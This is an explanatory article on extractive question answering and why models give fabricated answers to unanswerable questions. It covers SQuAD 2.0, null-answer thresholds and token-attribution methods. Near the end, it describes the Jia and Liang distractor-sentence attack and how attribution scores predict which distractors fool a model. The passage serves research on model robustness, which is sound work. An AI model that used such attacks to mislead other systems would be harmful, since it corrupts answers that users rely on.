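# Fabricated answers to unanswerable questions in extractive question answering: misleading tokens and abstention

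## How a model answers from a passage, and what happens when the answer is missing

Extractive question answering is a natural language processing task in which a model receives a question and a passage and has to answer the question from the passage. In the classical form, the answer is a span, an unbroken run of words copied from the passage, such as a name, a date or a short phrase. The task began as a test of machine reading. It is now also the last step in systems that retrieve a passage from a collection of documents and answer from it.

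Retrieval does not always find a passage that contains the answer. A question is unanswerable when the supplied passage does not contain its answer, even if the model learned the answer in training. The model should then abstain, or decline to answer. Models often respond anyway, usually with a name, date or phrase that fits the subject of the question but does not answer it. Researchers have tried to trace these false answers to the words that produced them, using attribution methods that score each input token's contribution to the output (a token is a word or a piece of one). They have also trained and prompted models to abstain more reliably. Both lines of work depend on how a model reaches an answer, which is easiest to follow in the span-selecting models of the late 2010s.

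### From span scores to an answer

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave extractive question answering its standard form with the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), which holds 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read one paragraph at a time, wrote up to five questions about it in their own words and highlighted each answer in the text. A system gets no list of options, so every span of the paragraph is a candidate. Two scores, both from 0 to 100, measure its output. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

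BERT, a language model from Google, is an example of a neural network that picks among the spans. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained it to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it on SQuAD by continuing the training on questions and answers. The network takes in the question and passage as a single sequence of tokens and computes a vector Tᵢ for the i-th token. Each vector can depend on every token in the sequence, so the vector for a word in the passage also carries information about the question.

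Fine-tuning for this task adds only two new vectors, a start vector S and an end vector E. The dot product S·Tᵢ is the start score of token i, a measure of how well it would serve as the first word of the answer. A softmax turns the start scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ)

The model scores each token as a possible end of the span in the same way, with E in place of S. A span from token i to token j has the score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Training increases the log-probabilities of the correct start and end.

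To allow for a missing answer, Devlin and colleagues made use of a special token that BERT places in front of every input, the classification token or CLS. They labelled each unanswerable training question with a span that starts and ends at CLS. If C is the vector at that token, the absence of an answer gets a score by the same formula as any span:

null score = S·C + E·C

The null answer is the output by which such a model reports that the passage has no answer. The model gives its best span only if

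best span score > null score + τ

and otherwise gives the null answer. Devlin and colleagues set the threshold τ on a separate set of development questions, at the value that produced the highest F1.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) gives an example of an unanswerable question from SQuAD 2.0, the later version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions added. According to the passage, Norman architecture in England followed the Anglo-Saxon and preceded the Early Gothic. The question is what type of architecture came after Early Gothic.

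As an invented example, suppose a BERT-type model gives "Norman" a start score of 4.1 and an end score of 3.8, for a total of 7.9. No other span scores higher, and the null score is 6.5. With τ = 0, the span must score above 6.5. It does, so the model outputs "Norman", a false answer. With τ = 2, the span must score above 8.5, so the model abstains. The model would abstain at any threshold of 1.4 or more.

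The margin of 1.4 means that the span is exp(1.4), or about 4, times as probable as the null answer, if the probability of each answer is the product of its start and end probabilities. The normalising sums cancel in this ratio because CLS is in the same softmax as the words of the passage. With a threshold of 2, the span must be exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as the null answer.

This procedure does not separately check whether the passage supports the answer. "Norman" is an architectural style, appears close to "Early Gothic" in the text, and would be correct if the question had "before" instead of "after". It will therefore probably score high unless training has made the network sensitive to that one word. The threshold can also suppress correct answers. If the "before" question produced the same margin of 1.4, τ = 2 would make the model decline a question that the passage does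 answer, an error called over-abstention.

Instead of computing the null score from the same two vectors as the spans, a model can use a separate classifier to predict whether an answer exists. Apel, Braude and colleagues (2023), in *MeeQA*, collected 48,009 question–answer pairs from transcripts of meetings, where participants often leave questions unanswered. They trained such a classifier on the CLS vector, and their system abstains only when both the classifier's prediction and the probability of the best span fall below thresholds. With DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, their method raised F1 on unanswerable test questions from 76.0 to 80.9 but lowered it slightly on answerable ones, from 75.9 to 74.3.

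### Why a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 always answers

Every training example in SQuAD 1.1, the version of the original dataset that BERT and its contemporaries used, has an answer. A model trained only on it has no null score to compare with the span scores. The softmax covers only the words of the passage, and its probabilities sum to one whatever the passage contains, so the model always returns the highest-scoring span. In the Early Gothic case, it would return "Norman" with a score of 7.9, and would also return it with a score of 0.3 if every other span scored lower. Given a passage about rainfall instead, the model would return a span about rainfall.

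Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, observed that when every passage in the training data is guaranteed to contain a correct span, a model only has to find the span most related to the question, without checking that the text entails the answer. They cited earlier research showing that simple matching of context and answer type did well on SQuAD, and that adding a distracting sentence to the passage misled models with good test scores.

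### SQuAD 2.0 and its unanswerable questions

Their remedy was SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the existing ones. Crowdworkers went through SQuAD articles paragraph by paragraph and wrote up to five questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to concern people, places or things in the paragraph, since word overlap would otherwise give it away. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, a phrase of the type that the question asked for, and the workers highlighted that phrase. They saw the original answerable questions while they wrote, which encouraged them to produce similar ones. (A passage closely related to a question that it does not answer is known as a hard negative, and training on such material has large effects of its own.)

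One paragraph on American conservation law mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph does not give, and highlighted "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the tempting wrong answer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 100 of the unanswerable questions at random from the development set and sorted them by hand.

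| Kind | Content of the passage | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | Hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | Which pharmacy functions have never been outsourced? | 9% |
| Antonym | The dinosaurs' extinction let rainforests spread | Whose extinction led rainforests to decline? | 20% |
| Entity, number or date swapped | Sea-level projection of the third assessment report | What did the fourth report project? | 21% |
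| Mutually exclusive phrase | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers | What did it give away unconditionally? | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Troops left a city, then returned and held it | After which battle did they leave for good? | 4% |
| Other missing information | A bacterium caused the Black Death | Who discovered the bacterium? | 24% |
| Answerable after all | – | – | 7% |

Each share comes from a sample of 100, so it could be off by several points. The Early Gothic question is closest to the antonym row, because it has "after" where the passage supports only "before". The last row gives the share of supposedly unanswerable questions that do have an answer. If 7% is about right, that is about 400 of the 5,945 such questions in the development set, and a model that finds the answer to one of them is marked wrong.

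Scores fell sharply on SQuAD 2.0, which was released in June 2018. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three existing architectures on it, all of which could predict that a question has no answer. The best of them, DocQA with ELMo word representations, scored 66.3 F1, down from 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. Humans scored 89.5 when the researchers combined their answers by majority vote. The best model's score was closer to the 48.9 that a program would get by abstaining on every question than to the human score. Abstaining scores that high because about half of the test questions are unanswerable, and a null answer earns full marks on each of those.

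The presence of unanswerable questions does not by itself explain the fall, because the same system did much better when the unanswerable examples were made automatically. It scored 83.0 F1 on questions paired with another paragraph of the same article and 89.6 on questions altered by rule-based word swaps. It scored only 67.6 on the development set of SQuAD 2.0, where people had written the unanswerable questions to look answerable.

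When the three systems answered an unanswerable question, between 49% and 55% of their answers exactly matched the highlighted wrong phrase. People who made the same mistake matched it 46% of the time. The count covers all the false answers in a development set with thousands of unanswerable questions, so it is good evidence that false answers often fall on a phrase of the right type from the right subject. It does not show which other words in the input drew the systems to that phrase.

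Scores recovered within months. BERT, which appeared in October 2018, used the null score and threshold described above to reach 83.1 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 5.1 points above the best previous system and 6.4 points below the human figure. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) cites Mark Yatskar's 2019 view that the dataset's unanswerable questions are generally easy to detect. That view is more consistent with BERT's result than with the results at release.

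### Language models that write their answers

A prompted language model receives the passage, the question and usually an instruction in one prompt. It writes its reply token by token and can choose from its whole vocabulary at each step, so the reply can contain words that are not in the passage. Unlike a span-extraction model, it does not rank spans or compute a null score.

A model prompted in this way has to abstain in words. Lavi and colleagues tried two prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, mid-sized models from Meta and Google. One prompt contained the passage, the question and a request to answer. The other also told the model to check first whether the question could be answered from the passage, and to reply "unanswerable" if it could not. They found that models in this setting tend to answer when they should abstain. When models do abstain, they may write only "unanswerable"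 or explain why, for instance that the passage gives the year of a man's death but not of his birth. Such replies are harder to count than null answers, so Lavi and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the replies into answers and abstentions. They checked 50 of the replies by hand, and GPT-4o mini had sorted all 50 correctly.

For the Early Gothic question, such a model might write "Norman", or it might explain that the passage does not cover what came next. It might also write "Decorated Gothic", the style that followed Early Gothic in England. That answer would be true, but it would come from the training data. The question is still unanswerable, because the definition concerns only what the passage contains.

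When test passages come from Wikipedia, a standard part of training data, it is hard to tell whether a model is answering from memory. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) therefore commissioned 17,954 documents about fictitious people and events, with 89,770 questions. About 20% of the questions are unanswerable because the question writers saw only a summary of each document. Monteiro and colleagues compared 18 models on a first portion of this set and on TriviaQA, an older dataset with factual passages. Every model did better on TriviaQA, although the difference was small for a few, including Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so this difference alone is weak evidence that the models rely on memory. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which some of the models received the questions without any passage, and their scores on TriviaQA barely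 dropped.

Two other datasets recur in research on missing answers. *Natural Questions* (Redfield, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages. Annotators marked a long answer (typically a paragraph), a short answer, or a null where they found none. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) contains 25,000 questions that each require two to four linked steps, and a stricter version adds unanswerable counterparts. Lavi and colleagues used adapted versions of both datasets, in which a similar paragraph without the answer replaces the one that held it.

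### Wrong extraction and invention

A false answer can come from the passage or from outside it. In wrong extraction, the model returns words from the passage that do not answer the question, as with "Norman". In invention, the model returns an answer that is not in the passage, whether or not it is true, so "Decorated Gothic" would count as invention here. A span-selecting model can make only the first error because it can only copy from the passage, while a model that generates text can make either. The distinction matters for attribution because a wrongly extracted answer has a definite location in the input, while much of an invented answer's content may come from training.

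Abdumalikov and colleagues measured how often each error occurs in T5-XL, a text-generating model they had fine-tuned on data from Natural Questions without allowing for missing answers. For questions from the evaluation set, they had ChatGPT write short excerpts that discuss the question and then mention the true answer without connecting the two. For the question of who played King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, such an excerpt might contain praise for the performance, followed by details of Jack Gleeson's life in Dublin. T5-XL took its answer from the excerpt in 73.1% of cases, gave an answer that was not in the excerpt in 26.5%, and abstained in 0.4%. A smaller version of the model gave similar results.

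These proportions depend on the set-up. Every excerpt was meant to contain a familiar and tempting name, which favours extraction. The researchers also counted an answer as extracted only if it matched the excerpt word for word, so some answers counted as invented may be rewordings. They read through a number of the invented answers and found no clear pattern.

They then replaced the true answer with another entity of the same type and repeated the test. The model extracted the name in that position 60.2% of the time, down from 70.7%, and invented an answer 35.8% of the time, up from 26.5%. Abdumalikov and colleagues take the drop in extraction as a sign that the model is more likely to give answers it saw in training. But familiarity cannot be the main reason for the copying, since the model still copied the substitute name in six cases out of ten, even though that name was neither correct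 nor supported by the excerpt.

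## How attribution assigns weight to tokens

Such counts show which name a model returned, but not which words of the question and passage led to it. Attribution methods estimate this. Each method takes a trained model, an input text and one number that the model computes from the text, such as the score of a span. It returns a score for every input token, usually positive if the token raised the number and negative if the token lowered it. (Some papers use "attribution" for a model's own pointer to the text behind its answer, which is called evidence citation here.)

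An attribution score describes how the model used a token, and it is faithful to the degree that the description matches the model's computation. A token can score high without supporting the answer. The main families of methods are plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and token removal, and they can give different scores for the same model and text.

An invented example makes the differences easy to see. Take the question of which type of architecture came after Early Gothic, and suppose that the score of the false answer "Norman" depends on three parts of the question:

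F = 2a + b + 2ab − 0.2c

Here a is 1 if the question contains "architecture" and 0 if it does not, and b and c do the same for "Early Gothic" and "after". The term 2ab is an interaction, which means that "architecture" and "Early Gothic" together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. With all three present, F = 4.8. (These numbers are unrelated to the scores invented for "Norman" earlier.) The word "after" makes "Norman" wrong, but it lowers the score by only 0.2.

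### Plain gradients

The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. In the example, the gradient is 2 + 2b for a, 1 + 2a for b and −0.2 for c. With all three phrases present, that gives 4, 3 and −0.2.

In a language model, each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, each with its own gradient. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common variant, input × gradient, which multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products to give one score per token.

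A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can miss an input's overall effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input is assigned no weight, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. In the same way, a word that determines a model's output can get a gradient score of zero if that output has levelled off.

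### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this by collecting gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of the i-th input number is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In practice a program averages the gradient over evenly spaced points, and the paper found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%. For the function that flattens out, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The input therefore gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

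In the "Norman" example the baseline is a = b = c = 0. At a fraction α of the way, all three equal α, so the gradient for a is 2 + 2α, which averages 3. The gradient for b is 1 + 2α, which averages 2, and the gradient for c is always −0.2. The scores 3, 2 and −0.2 add up to 4.8, the value of F. This property is called completeness, and it holds for any model whose output is differentiable almost everywhere:

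Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the chosen baseline, so a different baseline can give different scores. If the baseline already contains "architecture", then a = 1, b = c = 0, and F starts at 2. The scores become 0, 3 and −0.2. "Architecture" falls from the highest score to 0 because it no longer differs from the baseline, and "Early Gothic" now gets the whole interaction.

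For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is zero. They note that this matches no valid text, but defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In a tutorial for Captum, an open-source attribution library, the baseline for a BERT model trained on SQuAD instead replaces the words of the question and passage with a padding token and leaves the classification and separator tokens in place.

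### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its share, called relevance, to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to a neuron that holds a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. The usual formula for a linear layer is

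Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)] Rⱼ

where wⱼᵢxᵢ is the contribution of input i to neuron j, zⱼ is the total that neuron j receives, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, so the token scores should again add up to the output.

Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, contain steps for which this formula was not made. An attention layer multiplies computed quantities by each other and passes some of them through a softmax. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for these steps. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half of the relevance of the product. Normalisation layers pass relevance on unchanged. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

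Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ(out) − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ(out))

and a constant term absorbs whatever relevance this approximation leaves over. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends relevance only through the vectors that they combine. It therefore gives no credit to the computation that set the weights, which is where a model matches words of the question with words of the passage.

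LRP applied to the formula for F assigns 2 to the term 2a, 1 to b, 2 to the interaction and −0.2 to c. Splitting the interaction equally between a and b gives 3 for a, 2 for b and −0.2 for c, the same as integrated gradients.

### Removing tokens

The most direct approach is to take a token out, run the model again and record the change. For a model output f, the leave-one-out score of token i is

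LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Removing "architecture" lowers F from 4.8 to 0.8, so it scores 4. Removing "Early Gothic" lowers F to 1.8, for a score of 3, and removing "after" raises F to 5, for a score of −0.2. The scores add up to 6.8, which is 2 more than F, because removing either of the first two phrases also removes their interaction, so the interaction is counted twice. The opposite error occurs when two words are redundant. Removing either one alone doesn't change F, so both score zero.

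Removing several tokens at once reduces the problem. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a common procedure that removes random subsets of the text, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear model to predict this probability from which parts are present. The fitted coefficients are the scores. In the example, fitting a linear model with a constant term to all eight combinations of the three phrases gives scores of 3, 2 and −0.2.

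| Method | "architecture" | "Early Gothic" | "after" | Sum | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 3 | −0.2 | 6.8 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 | 2 | −0.2 | 4.8 | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |
| LRP with equal splitting | 3 | 2 | −0.2 | 4.8 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Removal of one token at a time | 4 | 3 | −0.2 | 6.8 | One extra forward pass per token |

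Every method correctly gives "after" almost no weight, since the invented model hardly uses the word. To see why the model failed, a person has to notice the near-zero score on the word that should have decided the question, as well as the high scores on the other two words.

### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

Attention weights look like ready-made attribution scores because a transformer already computes them. In each attention head, every position in the text gets a set of positive weights, summing to one, over the positions it can draw on. The head multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

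A large attention weight on a short value vector adds little to this sum, and later layers can cancel what it adds. Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot show that a word lowered a score. They are also not specific to one output. In a model that writes its answer, the weights at the last position are the same whether the next word being explained is "Norman" or "unanswerable". *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes a partial fix that multiplies each weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight.

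Much of the attention also goes to tokens with little content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. In Captum's BERT example, the raw weights are concentrated on the separator and classification tokens and on each token's own position.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ranked the tokens of SQuAD 2.0 passages by several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They blanked out the top-ranked tokens and measured how much probability the correct next token kept, then blanked out everything else in the passage and measured again. The gap between the two results was 72.4 points for attention averaged over the model, 61.6 for integrated gradients and −3.3 for plain gradients. Their own method,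 which passes the target word's output vector back through the network, reached 74.8.

Two features of this test probably helped attention. The ranking covered only tokens inside the passage, so the first token of the prompt could not take up the weight, and the model could copy the correct answer from a single place. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, averaged attention scored 11.5, against 30.2 for the paper's method.

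Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. Attention carries information about influence, but removal experiments are needed to show which heads carry it. Heads have different functions, so a plain average mixes useful weights with irrelevant ones. In one of their examples, a model had to find the shortest field goal in a match report. One head attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. The researchers used removal experiments to learn a separate coefficient for each head, and the combined weights performed about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every example.

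### Which output to attribute

Each attribution explains one number, and a span-selecting model produces several. Attributing the score of "Norman" shows why that span scored high. Attributing the null score shows what raised or lowered the score for "no answer". Attributing the difference between the two scores shows why the model answered instead of abstaining, because the model decides whether to answer by comparing this difference with its threshold.

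The three can rank tokens differently. Suppose that the invented model has the null score N = 2 + 1.5a + 0.5c, which comes to 4.0 for the full question. The span score of 4.8 is higher, so with a threshold of zero the model outputs "Norman". Integrated gradients from the zero baseline give:

| Token | Span score F | Null score N | Difference F − N |
|---|---|---|---|
| "architecture" | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
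| "Early Gothic" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "after" | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Sum | 4.8 | 2 | 2.8 |

"Architecture" contributes most to the span score, but half of that contribution cancels because the word also raises the null score. "Early Gothic" contributes most to the decision to answer. The last column is the first minus the second, since integrated gradients preserve sums and differences, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call linearity. It sums to 2.8 because the difference between the span and null scores rises from −2 at the baseline to 0.8 for the full question.

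A model trained only on SQuAD 1.1 has no null score, so only the first column can be computed for it. Captum's tutorial attributes only the start and end scores of the predicted answer, each separately. For each input, it uses the token with the highest start score, so the token can change between the baseline and the actual input. To explain a particular false answer, one has to hold that answer's position fixed.

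For models that write their answers, the nearest equivalent is a contrastive explanation. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explains why a model produced one word instead of another, such as why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) computes such an explanation from the difference between the two words' logits, the scores a model gives possible next words before the softmax. A token's contribution to this difference is its contribution to one word's logit minus its contribution to the other's. For abstention, the natural pair to compare is the first token of the false answer and the first token of "unanswerable". This is an imperfect match for the null score because a model can decline in many different words.

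### How researchers test faithfulness

Most tests of attribution scores remove tokens and compare the effect with the scores. In a deletion test, researchers remove the highest-scoring tokens and check that the model's output changes sharply. A sufficiency test keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and checks that the output stays largely the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the linear datamodeling score. They remove random sets of tokens, use the summed scores of the remaining tokens to predict each output, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Other researchers correlate the attribution scores directly with leave-one-out scores.

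All of these tests feed the model damaged text. If the output falls, the missing word may have mattered, or the text may have become unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated these causes from a fault in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the concern in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effect of an intervention within a set tolerance and that the model has seen that kind of altered input in training. Gradients fail the first condition, and removal methods fail the second.

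Comparisons are also unfair if one method leaves more of the text in place than another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore keeps the share of text retained equal across methods.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, argue that agreement with human labels can show only whether an explanation is plausible. They want attribution to reveal a model's deficiencies, which are usually cases where the model does not behave as a person would.

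### The dispute over weight on the answer span

De Cao and colleagues compared attribution methods on a BERT model trained on SQuAD. In their main example, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage places the Panthers at the San Jose State facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. Two existing methods that perturb the input with noise put most of the weight on the answer itself, "Stanford University", which the researchers call misleading. An exact search for the smallest sufficient text kept only the answer and discarded even the question.

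Given only the words "Stanford University", the model will return them, but this does not show that it ignored the rest of the text when it had all of it. Inferring that it did is an error called hindsight bias. The same problem appears in a task with a known solution. A network trained to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s was over 99% accurate, so it must have counted both the 8s and the 1s. Yet the search for a smallest sufficient input always kept just one digit.

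DiffMask trains a small classifier on each layer of the model. Each classifier uses the hidden states up to its layer to help predict which input tokens the model doesn't need. A learned neutral vector then replaces those tokens, and the model runs again. The classifiers are trained to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the output nearly the same. Because they learn from the whole training set and use only the model's internal states, they cannot tailor the mask to a single answer after the fact. A token's score is its expected chance of being kept.

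In the Broncos example, DiffMask kept the question, the word for practising in both sentences, and all the named places that could have been answers. This gives a richer account of how the model chose its answer. DiffMask also matched the known solution of the counting task almost perfectly. For question answering, however, the researchers compared the methods only by inspecting a few examples by eye.

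Achtibat and colleagues work from nearly the opposite assumption. One of their tests uses SQuAD 2.0 questions that the model answered correctly, and a method succeeds on a question if its highest-scoring token lies inside the correct answer. With Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP succeeded on 96% of questions and integrated gradients on 68%. The researchers present this as a test of plausibility and concede that a model may also use other text. The objection of De Cao and colleagues is stronger for a false answer, because heavy weight on "Norman" would show only that the model chose "Norman".

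### Disputes over integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients have done poorly on large transformers in several comparisons. Achtibat and colleagues deleted tokens from the most relevant down and from the least relevant up, and measured faithfulness as the area between the two curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMa 2-7b, integrated gradients scored 4.05 and AttnLRP 10.93. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients give far too much credit to tokens early in the text, and says that they work well only if the inputs along the path resemble real ones. Inputs along a path that starts at zero vectors do not. De Cao and colleagues also suspected that the zero baseline was the problem when integrated gradients showed no clear pattern on the Broncos passage.

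Relevance propagation has a different weakness: it can give different scores to the inputs of two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, relevance propagation assigns 6 to each of them and 12 to the 4. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to every input in both networks.

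The formula for "Norman" has the same problem. Rewriting it as F = 2a(1 + b) + b − 0.2c does not change any question's score, but equal splitting now gives "architecture" 2 instead of 3 and assigns the remaining 1 to the constant inside the brackets.

In a small image-classifying network built in two equivalent ways, AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at 0.79, while integrated gradients' scores agreed perfectly. Integrated gradients were still inaccurate, with a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. The network's attention layers had no softmax. In ordinary transformers, softmax prevents the reordering that relates the two versions, so the proof applies to them only by analogy.

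You et al. then tested BERT on sentences from film reviews, where AttnLRP correlated with leave-one-out at 0.22 and the simpler CP-LRP at 0.52. They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule for much of the gap. On longer reviews, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

| Method | Deletion and recovery, SQuAD 2.0, Llama-3.1-8B (Jantsch and colleagues) | Deletion curves, Wikipedia, LLaMa 2-7b (Achtibat and colleagues) | Correlation with leave-one-out, film-review sentences, BERT (You and colleagues) |
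|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.75 | −0.07 | – |
| Input × gradient | 29.15 | 0.18 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 61.61 | 4.05 | −0.05 |
| Attention combined across layers | 28.85 | −3.49 | 0.08 |
| CP-LRP | – | 7.85 | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP | – | 10.93 | 0.22 |

The columns use different scales, so only scores within the same column are comparable. The columns also rank the methods differently. AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on deletion curves but worse on leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is an uncertain standard because, in a deletion test on the longer reviews, it scored 3.14 while AttnLRP scored 6.36.

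No direct reply to You and colleagues seems to have appeared. Some later evidence suggests that the choice of propagation rule may matter less in practice. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found LRP the most faithful method on transformers trained on gene data, and in one model a different attention rule produced nearly the same rankings, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946. However, *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing LRP rules lose faithfulness because they ignore the signals that encode word order. That could matter for questions that depend on "before" and "after".

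The two SQuAD tests described here measured how well scores explain correct answers, and the other tests covered different tasks. None of them shows that any method is faithful when the passage lacks the answer. An attribution for a false answer is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which one can test by editing the highlighted words and rerunning the model.

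## What attribution shows about false answers

An attribution for a false answer may give high scores to misleading tokens, which are words that fit the subject of the question but do not support the answer. "Architecture" and "Early Gothic" were such tokens in the invented example. Evidence from real models is limited. The largest study of false answers covers 1,000 test cases, and in every one the passage still contained the right answer. For passages that lack the answer, there are only a few examples and some experiments on related tasks.

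### Distractor sentences and ignored question words

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied QANet, which then had the best F1 on SQuAD (84.6). They used integrated gradients with an empty question as the baseline and left the passage unchanged, so only the question's words received scores.

The false answers came from an attack that Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2017. It adds a distractor to the passage, a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but is about something else. The attacker starts with a sentence that answers the question, replaces its nouns and adjectives with antonyms and its names with similar ones, and has crowdworkers check the grammar. The right answer stays in the passage, so the model's answer should not change.

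Mudrakarta and colleagues first examined 100 of these attacks. In one, the question was whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV, and the model gave little weight to the word "Super". Adding a distractor in which Crowton took the place of Jeff Dean after "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer. If "Super" hardly affects the output, a sentence about some other bowl can match the question almost as well. But the distractor also has a different number and a different person, so the low weight on "Super" can be only part of the explanation. Distractors also worked when they contained a content word from the question that was missing from the original passage, such as "hotel" in a question about where the Panthers stayed.

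Attacks that added a misleading sentence to the passage tended to fail when the sentence left out a question word with high attribution. For example, "Australia" had high attribution in a question asking where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. The model answered correctly when the added sentence ranked Adelaide seventh in New Zealand, but not when it ranked Adelaide seventh in Australia. The researchers also moved the second sentence to the front of the passage, as they did in three of the five attacks they repaired, so the wording may not be the only cause. In another attack, on a question asking who was Count of Melfi, only one word changed. The model answered correctly when the added sentence made Jeff Dean the mayor of Bracco, but gave a wrong answer when "Melfi" replaced "Bracco".

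The researchers then tested the pattern on 1,000 attacks against questions the model had answered correctly, and the distractor fooled it in 508 cases. They separated out the cases in which the distractor lacked a highly weighted noun or adjective from the question.

| | Highly weighted word missing from the distractor | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Attack failed | 63% | 40% |
| Attack succeeded | 37% | 60% |
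| Approximate number of cases | 400 | 600 |

The last row follows from the others, since only a split of about 400 to 600 gives 492 failures in total. Predicting each outcome from the missing word would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success. Attribution therefore gave some information about which distractors would work, but not much. The comparison also does not control for word overlap, which may explain part of the difference, because a distractor that keeps the important words probably resembles the question more in general.

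These results differ from the case of an unanswerable question in three ways. The model had no null answer, so it could not have abstained. Every passage still contained the right answer, so the distractor had to outscore a correct span. The attributions scored only question words, on the original passage, so they explain the model's correct answers. No one computed attributions for the false answers or measured how much weight the distractor's words carried.

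If a word has almost no influence on a model's output, changing it can make a question unanswerable without changing the model's answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues came closest to showing this with a model that answers questions about images. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, it correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when asked how fast the bricks were speaking. In a larger test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually got little weight, such as "tweet" or "copyrights". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It had to choose from a fixed list of 3,000 common answers, which probably made such errors more likely.

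### A wrong answer next to a highly weighted word

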